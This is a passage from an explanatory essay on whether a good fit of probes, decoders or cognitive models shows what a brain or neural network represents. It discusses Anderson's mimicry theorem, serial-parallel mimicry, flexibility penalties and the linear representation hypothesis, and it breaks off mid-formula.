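# When does fitting a flexible model to data show what a system represents?

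## Fitting a model and claiming a representation

In cognitive science, a representation is an internal state of a system that stands for something. A pattern of firing in the visual cortex might stand for the slant of a line. A list of numbers inside a language model, a program that predicts text, might stand for the fact that a word is a noun. Researchers cannot directly observe what a state stands for, so they fit an adjustable model to the system's behaviour or to recordings of its internal activity. If the model fits well, they conclude that the system represents the pattern the model describes. Psychologists, neuroscientists and people who study artificial neural networks all draw this inference, and some in each field think it is a bad one.

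### Parameters, probes and held-out data

A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A straight line has two, its slope and its height. Fitting the line to a scatter of points means adjusting both until it passes as close to the points as possible, and the fit is how close it gets. A line will miss most of a dozen scattered points, but a curve with twelve parameters can pass through all of them, even if their positions are random. Such a curve overfits, meaning it matches the chance variation in one sample and will do badly on the next. The usual protection is to hold out some of the data, fit the model to the rest, and score it only on the held-out part. This matters most for a flexible model, one with enough parameters to fit many different patterns of data.

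An artificial neural network is itself a fitted model, with many parameters arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and passes the new list to the next layer. The weights are the parameters and stay fixed after training, while the lists change with the input. The numbers in these lists are called activations, one for each unit in the layer. Machine-learning researchers often call any such list a "representation", as Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). Networks uncontroversially have representations in this thin sense. The debate is about a thicker sense, in which saying that a network represents a property helps explain what the network does.

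To look for a property in a network, researchers train a probe, a separate model that predicts the property from the network's activations while the network stays fixed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a network that sorts texts by sentiment. A researcher runs sentences through the trained network, records the activations at one layer, and pairs each record with a label unrelated to sentiment, such as a word's part of speech. The researcher then trains the probe to predict those labels and scores it on a separate set of examples, a split that *Conditional probing* (2021) includes in its description of the method. If the score is good, the property is decodable, meaning that a stated kind of probe can predict it from the activations on data not used to train the probe.

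The simplest common design is the linear probe, which uses only a weighted sum of the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write it as

softmax(Ah + b)

where h is the list of activations, A is a table of weights with one row for each possible label, and b adds a constant to each label's score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Their probe with one hidden layer is

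softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

with the constants left out for brevity. W₁ and W₂ are two tables of weights, and g replaces every negative number with zero. That kink lets the probe respond to combinations of activations that no weighted sum can pick out. It also brings in a lot of parameters. For 45 part-of-speech tags and a layer of 1,000 units, the linear probe has 45,000 weights, and a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units has 1,045,000. When Hewitt and Liang tried both designs on ELMo, an early language model, accuracy came out at 97.2% and 97.3%. The extra million parameters bought almost no accuracy on the real labels, though they bought a good deal of capacity to learn arbitrary ones, which is what Hewitt and Liang's measure of selectivity brings out.

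Probing is a form of decoding, which predicts a property from a system's internal state. Encoding models predict the internal state from the property. Neuroscientists have long used both, as *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out. The two methods can give very different results for the same system, because decoding succeeds if the property can be read from any part of the activity, whatever else the activity reflects, while an encoding model succeeds only to the extent that the property accounts for the activity.

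Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, caution against treating a decoder as a model of mechanism. A sensory system works from the stimulus inwards, while a decoder that recovers the stimulus works back from the recorded activity. Its weights can also mislead. A good decoder may put a large weight on a recording site that carries only noise, because subtracting that noise makes the signal from a neighbouring site clearer.

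Kriegeskorte and Douglas also show how little a held-out score can mean. They expect a linear decoder trained on brain responses to one photograph of a cat and one of a dog to succeed on new recordings of responses to the same two photographs. They expect this even for recordings from the retina, where responses to cats in general and dogs in general are too entangled for a linear decoder to separate. The held-out recordings rule out only overfitting to measurement noise. Adding more photographs does not help if the same ones are used for training and testing. To support a claim about cats and dogs in general, the decoder has to work on photographs of cats and dogs that were not in the training set.

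### Two lamps

Suppose a small network receives signals from two lamps. One unit carries a, which is +1 when the left lamp is on and −1 when it is off. Another unit carries b, which does the same for the right lamp. (This b is not the constant in the probe formula.) All four combinations of on and off are equally common.

| a | b | Do the lamps differ? | g(a − b) + g(b − a) | ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
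| +1 | +1 | no | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | 0 | +1 |

A linear probe recovers a without error by putting a weight of 1 on the left-lamp unit and 0 on the other. It cannot recover whether the lamps differ, a property called XOR, for "exclusive or". To do so, its score, ua + vb + c, would have to be positive when the lamps differ and negative when they match. The two "yes" rows would then require u − v + c > 0 and −u + v + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. The two "no" rows would require u + v + c < 0 and −u − v + c < 0, which gives c < 0, a contradiction. A linear probe can therefore get at most three of the four rows right.

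A probe with a hidden layer can compute whether the lamps differ. One hidden unit can compute a − b and another b − a, each with negative values set to zero. Their sum is 2 when the lamps differ and 0 when they match, so a threshold at 1 separates the cases.

Alternatively, we can keep the probe linear and add a unit to the network that carries the product ab. A linear probe with a weight of −1 on that unit and 0 on the others is then perfect.

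The same contrast appears in brains. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* analyses a navigation task in which the rewarded direction is the XOR of two cues. A linear decoder can recover that direction from cells that respond to the two cues in combination, but not from cells that carry one cue each. Cells that respond to combinations also occur in V2, an early visual area. *From sensory to perceptual manifolds* suggests that they add a dimension to the population's activity there, much as the product unit does here.

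*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while linear probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% at one of the middle layers. Colour is the XOR of ownership and whose turn it is, so a network can make ownership easy to extract without doing the same for colour.

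People disagree about whether the lamp network with two units represents the fact that the lamps differ, or whether only the network with three units does. Much of this disagreement arises because people use the verb "represent" to make five different claims.

### Five claims

The weakest claim, the information claim, is that the property can in principle be worked out from the internal state. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of smoke, which carries information about fire because knowing whether there is smoke reduces uncertainty about whether there is fire. The standard measure is mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is entropy, the average surprise at finding out X's value, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. Before a and b are known, the lamps are equally likely to differ or match, so whether they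 differ has one bit of entropy. Knowing a and b removes all of that uncertainty, so these two units carry the full bit and the product unit adds no information.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) takes the purpose of probing to be estimating mutual information, and therefore recommends the best-performing probe regardless of its complexity. That is the right advice if the claim is about how much information a system carries about a property. But a system can easily carry information about things it doesn't represent. Yetman's map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, and it would be odd to call it a map of ink.

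The readability claim is that a simple reader can extract the property from the state. Whether this is true depends on the reader. For the lamps' difference, the claim holds only in the three-unit network if the reader is linear, but in both networks if the reader has one hidden layer. One reason to prefer linear readers is that a single downstream neuron could compute a weighted sum. Kriegeskorte and Douglas report that neuroscientists sometimes call information that can be read this way "explicit". *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) objects that most layer-to-layer steps in language networks are nonlinear, so a linear probe can be a poor stand-in for what the next layer can extract.

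The geometry claim is that the property organises most of the variation in the internal state. In the three-unit network, the product ab accounts for a third of the variance. Shrinking that unit's signal to a tenth of its size reduces the share to about 0.5%, but a linear probe with a weight ten times as large still scores 100%. Large weights also occur in less contrived circuits. *Compressed Computation* (2025) works through a toy network in which the largest readout weight is 4 for one of the basic features and about 13.3 for the XOR of two features. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights will therefore tend to favour the basic feature when both would fit.

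Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, test a representation's geometry by reversing the linear probe. They fit an encoding model, a linear map from the property to the activations, and compute how much of the variance in the activations it explains. In one simulation they trained two versions of a network to output the same pair of hidden variables, one with a penalty on large weights and one without. Ordinary linear probes scored perfectly on both. In reverse, the variables explained 99% of the variance in the penalised network's activations and 78% in the other's. A low reverse score is ambiguous, as Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge, because a property that the network encodes faithfully along a curve will also score low.

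None of this shows whether the network uses the property. The use claim is that the system's later processing depends on the property as encoded there. Suppose the lamp network's only job is to run a fan whenever the left lamp is on, and its output takes a weight of 1 from the unit carrying a and 0 from everything else. Suppose also that the product unit's signal is made ten times as large, so that it accounts for 98% of the variance. For "the lamps differ", the information claim, the readability claim (with a linear probe) and the geometry claim all hold. The use claim fails, because deleting the product unit would not change when the fan runs.

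A system can also depend on information that a linear probe cannot find. If the two-unit network had a later layer that computed the size of a − b and lit a warning when it was not zero, the warning would depend on whether the lamps differ, even though no linear probe can extract that from the two units. It is debatable whether those units already encode whether the lamps differ or only the values needed to compute it. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) similarly distinguishes the many decoders that are tools for estimating how much information a brain region carries from models of the neural code, which have to capture how later processes in the brain extract that information. Testing whether a system uses information normally requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing an internal state to see whether the output changes as predicted.

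The final claim, about content, is that the state stands for the property and can therefore misrepresent it. Harding's three criteria for representation are information, use, and this possibility of error. In Harding's imagined example of error, a language model classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher explains that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. The explanation works only if some state of the model can misrepresent a noun as a verb. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* gives a perceptual example, in which a participant reports that a line tilted at 30 degrees is tilted at 25. Either the brain misrepresented the line, or it represented the line correctly and something interfered downstream.

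Researchers score a probe against the actual state of the lamps, so the score doesn't distinguish the network's errors from the probe's. If a fault drives the product unit to −1 while both lamps are on, a probe that reads the unit correctly still loses a point.

A probe's good score on held-out data is most directly evidence of readability by that kind of probe. Researchers disagree about which of the other claims a good fit supports, and under what conditions. One position, rooted in psychology, holds that fit alone cannot reveal a system's inner form because of mimicry, meaning that models that assume different inner workings can predict the same data. Defenders of probing hold that a network represents a property if a suitably simple probe can extract it from the activations. Their critics hold that a decodable property is only a fact about the activations until someone shows that the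 system uses it.

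## The case that a good fit cannot reveal inner form

Psychologists in the 1970s disagreed about what happens when someone pictures a chessboard with their eyes closed. Imagery theorists held that people store what they see in a spatial code, something like a picture. Their opponents held that people store it as propositions, in the same code that stores the meaning of sentences. Propositions are abstract statements that can be true or false and follow explicit rules of construction. Both sides had experiments that seemed to support them. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioural experiments could not settle the disagreement.

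His reason was that a representation on its own predicts nothing. A grid of dots in the head has no effect on behaviour until one process fills it in and another reads it. An experiment therefore tests a representation together with such processes, and a theorist who prefers a different representation can get the same predictions by adjusting the processes.

On this view, much of the evidence for mental pictures was evidence about processes. Cooper and Podgorny asked people to recognise polygons with 6 to 24 points, and the extra points did not slow them down. This suggested that people were using a template, which matches a whole shape at once. Anderson replied that a system can process propositions in parallel too, as his theory of memory, ACT, assumed. He also doubted the result, because the decoys for the complex polygons differed from the originals at more points, so people could have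 spotted them while remembering a smaller share of the shape.

### Anderson's construction

Anderson then proved a general version of the point. He described a model M with three functions. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal state I. Transformation, T, turns one internal state into another. Decoding, D, turns an internal state into a response R.

E(S) = I  
T(I) = I′  
D(I′) = R

Now take a rival theory with different internal states and a different encoding, E*. Anderson asked for a map f from the states of M to the states of the rival that meets these conditions:

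- f is one-to-one, so states that differ in M also differ in the rival.
- A step-by-step procedure can compute its inverse, f⁻¹, which translates the rival's states back.
- Translating back the rival's encoding of any stimulus gives M's encoding of it, E(S) = f⁻¹(E*(S)).

Together these ensure that the rival never merges two stimuli that M keeps apart. Anderson called this the preservation of internal distinctions. If it holds, we can build the rival's processes out of M's:

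T* = f · T · f⁻¹  
D* = D · f⁻¹

The functions apply from right to left, so T* translates a state back into M's format, does what M would have done, and translates the result forward again. Starting from f(I), the rival's counterpart of I, it gives

T*(f(I)) = f(T(f⁻¹(f(I)))) = f(T(I))  
D*(f(I)) = D(f⁻¹(f(I))) = D(I)

The rival passes through the counterpart of every state that M passes through, and it ends with the same response.

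Suppose one network stores (a, b), the states of the left and right lamps, each 1 or −1, and another stores (a, ab). The map f(a, b) = (a, ab) is one-to-one, and its inverse takes (x, y) to (x, xy), because a times ab is b. Both networks must compute whether the lamps differ and whether they would differ if someone flipped the left switch. The first network compares its two numbers to determine whether the lamps differ, and models the flip by changing the sign of the first number. The second only checks whether its second number is −1, and models the flip by changing the sign of both numbers.

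No series of questions and answers will tell these networks apart. A linear probe will, because it can read b only from the first network and whether the lamps differ only from the second. The networks' behaviour shows that both carry enough information to give the right answers, but it doesn't show the form in which they carry it.

The conditions on f are easier to meet than they look. Anderson showed how to construct a suitable f whenever both encodings are primitive recursive functions, a very large class of computable functions for which the amount of computation can be limited in advance. He also assumed both camps agreed that propositions can express everything in a picture.

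Matching M's response times requires a further assumption. If the rival translates back, transforms and translates forward, it must perform three operations in the time M takes to perform one. Anderson assumed that the rival had faster hardware, arguing that nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out. He added that the three-step procedure only proves that some T* exists, and that a much simpler T* often gives the same result.

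Anderson's worked example was a task in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. In the picture model, the letter is a grid of 1s and 0s. T turns the grid through a small angle at each tick of a clock until the letter is upright, and D compares the result with a stored grid. In the propositional model, a letter R is a list of statements giving the shapes and lengths of its six line segments, the angles between them, and the direction of each key point from the letter's axis. The formal recipe for T* would convert this list into a grid, turn the grid, and convert it back. But turning a letter changes only the directions of the points, so T* can add a small angle to each direction instead. Both models take longer over letters that start further from upright. One objection is that a list of angles has no reason to change slowly. Anderson replied that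 making an angle change in small steps is no more arbitrary than making a picture turn in small steps.

He made an exception for physiological data. If researchers found a grid of activity on the brain's surface laid out like the object a person was picturing, he thought it would be unreasonable to keep doubting the picture theory. He did not expect such evidence soon. The best evidence in 1978 was that the right half of the brain does better at spatial tasks and the left half at verbal ones, but he pointed out that the two halves might hold different procedures for using the same propositions.

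This exception matters for artificial networks because researchers can record every activation. Anderson's theorem is about behaviour and does not apply directly to probes, although a similar theorem about interventions on neural networks raises the problem in another form. His basic point still applies, because what a probe finds depends on both the activations and the probe, much as behaviour depends on both a representation and the processes that operate on it.

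### What the critics established

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, accepted that Anderson had proved a theorem but denied that it supported his conclusions. In his view, Anderson's errors included assuming that an invertible function always connects the states of rival theories, and holding that a propositional model deserves equal credit whenever it can account for the data behind an image model. He argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively.

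For example, a computer could store whole numbers in the usual way or as lists of prime exponents, so that 12, which is 2² × 3, becomes (2, 1), and 18, which is 2 × 3², becomes (1, 2). With exponents, it can easily multiply 12 by 18 by adding the lists to get (3, 3), which is 2³ × 3³, or 216. But to add 12 and 18, it has to convert both numbers, add them, and factorise the answer. The two formats correspond one-to-one, so Anderson's theorem applies. Yet if basic operations take a fixed time, a computer that multiplies large numbers quickly and adds them slowly is probably using exponents. Anderson could reply that a computer using the usual format would show the same timing if it had faster hardware for multiplication and slower hardware for addition. The strength of that reply depends on what we know about the hardware.

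In *Rules and Representations*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1988) distinguished weak from strong equivalence. Two mechanisms are weakly equivalent if they have the same input-output behaviour, and strongly equivalent if they also produce it in the same way. He imagined two theories that predict the same response times. One calculates each time from an equation, while in the other the time reflects how many operations the mechanism performs. Psychologists would prefer the second, he said, because they treat response time as an indication of how much computation took place. He also distinguished a system's functional architecture, its fixed basic machinery, from the rules and representations that run on it.

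This is a good answer to a theorist who fits response times with an arbitrary formula, but it is weaker against Anderson's construction, in which the rival takes exactly as many steps as the original. Counting steps will distinguish the two only if we know which steps the architecture can perform as single operations, and we need evidence for that from outside the experiment. Pylyshyn made a stronger point when he said that a claim can be definite before anyone knows how to test it. For example, the lamp networks differ inside even if no one opens them.

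Anderson was right that fit to behaviour cannot determine the format of a representation if the processes are free to vary, but his critics were right that they are not usually that free. Anderson partly agreed. He thought that parsimony and efficiency might show whether people use one code or several, though not what the codes are like. For example, if complexity slows the matching of words but not of pictures, a single-code theory has to suppose that the mind leaves some of its capacity for parallel processing unused whenever it handles words, which he called "outrageously inefficient". He also did not think that psychologists should give up on models. A model with many equivalents can still fail to fit the data, and that rules out the equivalents too.

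### One at a time or both at once

Anderson mentioned that the same difficulty arises in another dispute, an example he credited to the mathematical psychologist James Townsend. The dispute is over whether people searching a display for a target examine the items one at a time (serially) or all at once (in parallel). One kind of model can mimic the other exactly, with no translation back and forth.

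In the parallel model, work on two items, A and B, starts at the same time. The times to finish A and B follow exponential distributions with rates u and w, respectively. An exponential process is memoryless, meaning that while it is still running, its chance of finishing in the next instant doesn't depend on how long it has been running.

The probability density for A finishing first, at time t₁, and B finishing a further t₂ later, has three factors. A finishes at t₁, which contributes u·e^(−u·t₁). B has not finished by then, which contributes e^(−w·t₁). B then takes another t₂, which contributes w·e^(−w·t₂), since having already run for t₁ makes no difference. Multiplied together, these give

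u·e^(−(u+w)·t₁) · w·e^(−w·t₂)

Now build a serial model. It starts with A with probability u/(u + w), and otherwise with B. It processes whichever item comes first at rate u + w. If B comes second, it processes B at rate w, and if A comes second, it processes A at rate u. The density for the same sequence of events is

[u/(u + w)] · (u + w)·e^(−(u+w)·t₁) · w·e^(−w·t₂)

The two factors of u + w cancel, leaving the same expression as before. The case where B finishes first works the same way with the letters swapped.

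With u = 3 and w = 1 per second, both models finish the first item after an average of 0.25 seconds, and that item is A three times out of four. The remaining item takes another second on average if it is B, or a third of a second if it is A. The average time to finish both items is therefore about 1.08 seconds in either model. Held-out data cannot tell the models apart, because they make the same predictions for every trial, past or future.

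A rise in response time with the number of items doesn't prove that search is serial either. Suppose a serial searcher takes an average of 1/v seconds per item. A parallel searcher with a fixed total capacity of v, shared equally among the unfinished items, also completes one item every 1/v seconds on average. With ten items left, each progresses at a rate of v/10, so together they finish at a rate of v. The two searchers have the same distribution of total search times.

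An experiment that changes one thing at a time is better at distinguishing the two models. Suppose we make item A fainter, and this slows only the processing of A. In the parallel model, a single parameter, u, falls. The serial model can fit just as well, but only if three parameters change by exactly the right amounts: the probability of starting with A, the rate for whichever item comes first, and the rate for A when it comes second. Nothing in the serial model implies that these changes should occur together, whereas the parallel model implies that they must. This is evidence for the parallel model if we are confident that faintness affects only the processing of A, but again the fit does not establish that assumption.

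### What a good fit leaves out

Mimicry is a problem even for two rigid models. Flexible models have a second problem, which Roberts and Pashler described in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000). They argued that psychologists were wrong to give credence to theories with adjustable parameters just because the theories fitted data closely. A reader also needs to know what the theory could not have fitted, how variable the data are, and whether other outcomes were likely.

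Suppose a theory of memory has a parameter that lets it predict any recall score between 40% and 60%, and people recall 50%. The theory can fit this result perfectly, but if the margin of error is 30 percentage points, the true score could easily lie outside the theory's range, so the experiment has hardly tested it. If the margin is 3 points, the result clearly agrees with the theory. Even then, it supports the theory only weakly if everybody already expected a score between 40% and 60%, because no likely result would have counted against the theory. It supports the theory much more strongly if a credible rival predicted 80%.

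Roberts and Pashler recommended identifying which results a theory rules out, checking how firmly the actual results fall within what it allows, and asking whether other plausible results would have contradicted it. They also claimed that there seemed to be no example in psychology of a theory that rested mainly on good fits and led to demonstrable progress.

Rodgers and Rowe replied in 2002 that theory development should begin with good fits, even if it should not end there. This is close to the position of Roberts and Pashler, who objected to people treating a good fit as sufficient support for a theory. A theory that cannot fit the data under any parameter setting has a serious problem, so fitting is a sensible first test, and sometimes a difficult one. In 1978 Anderson thought that no model of imagery came close to accounting rigorously for the known results. But passing the test shows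 only that the theory is still viable.

### Measuring flexibility

If flexibility is the trouble, we might measure it and mark flexible models down. The simplest penalties count parameters. Two standard scores, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, are

AIC = −2 ln L + 2k  
BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

where L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the model, k is the number of adjustable parameters and n is the number of observations. Lower scores are better. With 100 observations, an extra parameter earns its place if it raises ln L by more than 1 under AIC, or by more than about 2.3 under BIC.

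The number of parameters can be a very poor measure of a model's flexibility. The curve sin(θx) has only one parameter, yet we can choose θ to put the curve above or below zero in any pattern we like at x = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. Setting θ to 11π makes the curve negative at 0.1 and positive at 0.01, and setting θ to 101π does the reverse.

A more sophisticated penalty comes from minimum description length, which treats the best model as the one that compresses the data most. One version of the score is

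−ln L + (k/2) ln(n/2π) + ln ∫ √det I(θ) dθ

Here θ stands for all the parameters, and I(θ) measures how sharply the model's predictions change as the parameters change. The integral adds this up over every allowed setting, so it roughly counts the distinguishable predictions the model can make. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore get different penalties. Navarro, in *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, credits Rissanen with developing this criterion and Pitt, Myung and Zhang with introducing it to psychology.

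Navarro says the criterion went wrong when she compared two theories of forgetting. In one, memory decays as y = a·exp(−bt), and in the other as y = a·exp(−bt^w), where t is time and w is an extra parameter. The first is the second with w fixed at 1, so it cannot be the more flexible of the two, but it came out as more flexible under the criterion. Navarro calls this result absurd but does not think it is a reason to go back to AIC or BIC, which have many flaws of their own.

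In 2015 Veksler, Myers and Gluck proposed a more direct measure, model flexibility analysis, which calculates the proportion of all possible data patterns that a model can predict. Evans, Howard and colleagues (2017), in *Model Flexibility Analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit*, objected that it does not reliably measure complexity and can fail even when one model is a special case of the other, where it is obvious which is more complex.

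A proportion of this kind depends on how finely we divide the possible outcomes. Suppose an experiment yields two percentages, and a model predicts only that they will be equal. If we divide each percentage into 10 bands, the model can produce 10 of the 100 possible combinations, a flexibility of 10%. If we divide each into 100 bands, the same model can produce 100 of 10,000, or 1%. The measure also gives a very implausible outcome as much weight as a likely one, which leaves Roberts and Pashler's third question unanswered.

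Evans and colleagues prefer established methods, including Bayes factors and cross-validation, which scores models on held-out data. A Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two models assigned to the observed result before their parameters were adjusted to fit it. If one model spread its probability evenly over ten outcomes and another spread it evenly over two, and both sets included the observed result, they gave that result probabilities of 1/10 and 1/2. The Bayes factor then favors the second model by five to one. This method penalizes flexibility because a model that could have fitted any outcome must have assigned each one a low probability.

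These methods help with overfitting but not with mimicry. For example, the serial and parallel models of two-item search can each be extended to have four parameters. The parallel model has one rate for each item while both are in progress and another for each item once the other is finished. The serial model has a probability of starting with A, one rate for whichever item comes first, and a separate rate for each item when it comes second. Every setting of one model corresponds to a setting of the other that makes identical predictions. The models have the same best fit, the same number of parameters and the same set of possible predictions, so AIC, BIC and minimum description length give them equal scores. A Bayes factor can favor one only if the researcher thinks some settings are more likely in one model than their counterparts are in the other.

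Navarro describes a case from her own work in which the statistically best representation was the wrong one for the next task. She and Michael Lee collected ratings of how similar people found nine items, each a circle, square or triangle in red, green or blue. The simplest adequate account placed the items in a four-dimensional space, where two dimensions arranged the colours in a triangle and the other two did the same for the shapes. Models of how people sorted the same items into categories did very badly when they used this space. People were attending to features such as "circle or not a circle", which none of the four dimensions matched. A representation with six yes-or-no features worked.

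In a sense, behaviour does reveal a representation here. But the two representations carry the same information about the nine items, and an invertible map connects them. Three yes-or-no coordinates, exactly one of which is "yes", give three points that form a triangle. The four-dimensional version failed because the model of attention could stress only whole dimensions. If it could stress any direction in the space, it could pick out circles too. As Anderson would have predicted, the sorting data counted against a representation combined with a particular theory of attention. How much we can conclude about the representation itself depends on how good that theory is.

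### The shape of a response-time distribution

Models of quick decisions seem to offer more to test, because they have to predict both how often people choose each answer and the full spread of response times, including the long tail of slow responses. In the best-known model, drift-diffusion, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries, and the boundary it reaches determines the choice. Another family of models has no moment-to-moment noise. Evidence for each answer grows at a constant rate within each trial, though the rate varies between trials, and the first answer to reach a threshold is chosen.

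Jones and Dzhafarov challenged both kinds of model in 2014. Their point is easiest to see in the straight-line version. If evidence grows at rate k towards a threshold of 100, the response comes at time 100/k. Suppose half of a person's responses take 0.4 seconds and half take 0.8. The model fits them perfectly if the rate is 250 per second on half the trials and 125 on the other half. We can fit any other set of response times the same way, by setting k on each trial to 100 divided by the time we need. If there are two possible answers, we do this for the chosen one and keep the other's rate too low to win. So if rates can vary across trials without limit, the model can fit any combination of choices and response times.

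These models therefore get their testable content from an assumption about the shape of that variation, usually that it follows a bell curve. Modellers had tended to treat this assumption as a technical convenience. Defenders of the models replied that nobody uses them with unrestricted variation, and that the versions in use can fail to fit data and sometimes have.

The reply shows that the working models are falsifiable. It is a weaker defence of the inference usually drawn from their success, that evidence actually accumulates towards a threshold. If a model that assumes a bell curve fits well, its success depends on accumulation and the bell curve together. A researcher with no independent reason to expect a bell curve should be reluctant to attribute the fit to accumulation alone.

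### Do fruit flies make decisions?

Inferring an inner process from a good fit is more ambitious when the system is not human. The philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that we can use mathematical models, rather than our intuitions about what counts as a mind, to show which other organisms have psychological capacities. One of her examples is a study that fitted the drift-diffusion model to fruit fly behaviour. Because the model also fits human decisions, she takes the fit as "an excellent source of confirmatory evidence", though not proof, that flies make decisions. She also takes it to support the claim that they accumulate evidence.

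Gamboa (2023), in *On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds*, examines the principle behind this, that quantitative similarity in behaviour is strong evidence of shared psychological processes. He first has to define "quantitative similarity". Figdor often writes as if researchers use models to discover a mathematical structure in behaviour, but it is unclear what it would mean for behaviour to contain such a structure, and philosophers of mathematics disagree about it. Gamboa proposes that two sets of behaviour are quantitatively similar when the same model fits both, which researchers can at least check.

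On this reading the principle is false of models in general, because some only summarise data. Snell's law predicts how far light will bend as it enters water without describing any process that bends it. Gamboa calls such models phenomenological, in contrast to process models, which describe a possible cognitive process behind the behaviour. If fitting a phenomenological model to people is no evidence of a psychological process in people, fitting it to flies too cannot show that flies share one. He argues that philosophers have not found a satisfactory way to tell the two kinds of model apart. His main conclusion is that even if they had, fitting a process model to behaviour would not, on its own, be strong evidence for any cognitive process, let alone one that flies share with us.

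For example, a response-time model's good fit supports the claim that flies accumulate noisy evidence only to the extent that the fit would have been less likely if they did not. If a straight-line model with suitably varying rates would have produced the same choices and times, the fit does not favour noisy accumulation over it. Finding that the noisy model also fits people does not help, because the straight-line model could fit them too. Even if brain recordings or other evidence established that humans accumulate noisy evidence, flies might produce the same curve by other means.

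Figdor could fairly answer that she claims only defeasible support, and that the model was not guaranteed to fit the flies' data. The second reply depends on what else the flies might plausibly have done, which is the question Roberts and Pashler raise. If the model would fit data from most simple insects, or from most simple machines that respond faster to stronger stimuli, its fit to the flies' data is unsurprising and supports very little.

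Figdor's other main example uses recordings from inside the brain. Suri and Schultz trained an artificial network to predict rewards by temporal-difference learning, in which the network compares successive predictions with each other and with any reward that arrives, then adjusts itself to reduce the error. When they compared the network with recordings from monkeys, its error signal resembled the activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrain, and its prediction signal resembled activity in the cortex and striatum. Figdor concludes that these populations of neurons learn to predict rewards in the same quantitative sense that whole animals do. Anderson's theorem does not cover this evidence, because the recordings come from inside the system. But the resemblance is still a fit, and it supports her conclusion only if neurons doing something else would have been unlikely to produce the same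 activity.

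## The case that what a probe can read is represented

Defenders of probing think that a good fit to a network's activations is much better evidence of what the network represents than a good fit to its behaviour. The pixels of a photograph determine whether it shows a lion, but you can't work that out from a weighted sum of them. If a weighted sum of the activations several layers later is enough, they argue, the layers in between must have done most of the computing, because a probe that only computes a weighted sum is too simple to have done it. They therefore call the result of those layers' computing a representation.

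The argument holds only if the probe is simple. Some defenders of probing still want the strongest probe they can train, because a weak one may miss information that the activations contain.

### Why use a linear probe?

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, presented linear probes as a general tool for studying networks and compared them to thermometers. Each layer computes its activations from the layer before, so it can lose information about a photograph but cannot add any. To illustrate what a network gains despite this, Alain and Bengio showed a picture of a lion beside a hex dump, which is an image file printed out as rows of code. The hex dump contains more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the picture.

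So the layers improve the form of the information. The last layer of a classifier has the same formula as a linear probe. Training therefore pushes the activations just below it into a form that weighted sums can read. Training doesn't push the earlier layers toward that form as directly, so their readability has to be measured.

Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on the layers of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 kinds. A probe on the input got 99% of new photographs wrong. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, with an almost unbroken fall in between. Part of this fall comes from the later probes having more inputs. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel into one number, which would give the probe at the input three numbers and the probes at the end 2,048. But the error also falls from 77% to 51% across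 the six blocks with 1,024 channels, where the probes are all the same size.

They also showed that a probe can give a negative result. They built a network of 128 layers, far too deep to train normally, and added a connection that let the signal skip the first half. Although the network learned to classify handwritten digits, probes found no useful signal in the skipped half. This partly meets Roberts and Pashler's demand that a fit be able to fail.

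When colleagues suggested probes with several layers, Alain and Bengio thought the idea was premature. Training a linear probe is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a false optimum, and the score depends on the activations and labels rather than on luck. Probes with hidden layers don't have this guarantee. Alain and Bengio also worried that a probe with too many inputs could fit even random labels, as large models can, and so measure nothing.

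Another argument is that a single unit later in the network could compute the same weighted sum as the probe. The probe is then a model of a unit that the network could have, but may not.

### The linear representation hypothesis

In much recent work, researchers assume that networks generally store properties in this readable form. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. In the usual version of the hypothesis, networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A list of a thousand activations is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and a weighted sum of the activations measures how far the point lies along one direction. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Adding the same list of numbers to the embeddings of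 "king" and "man" gives roughly the embeddings of "queen" and "woman".

Such regularities can depend heavily on the choice of examples. GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, reportedly solved 75% of one collection of analogies of this kind and fewer than 30% of a larger one.

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, that some features are. The strong version looks false. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and no single direction puts seven points on a circle in order, although two weighted sums together can locate each day. Another kind of network encodes a word's position in a sequence in concentric shells. The weak version can't be refuted, because any feature that turns out not to be a direction can be counted as an exception.

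Their remedy is to make the claim about one case at a time. The researcher names a model, a layer, a feature and a set of inputs, and sets a tolerance ε in advance. The feature is linearly represented there if some table of weights W and some constants b satisfy

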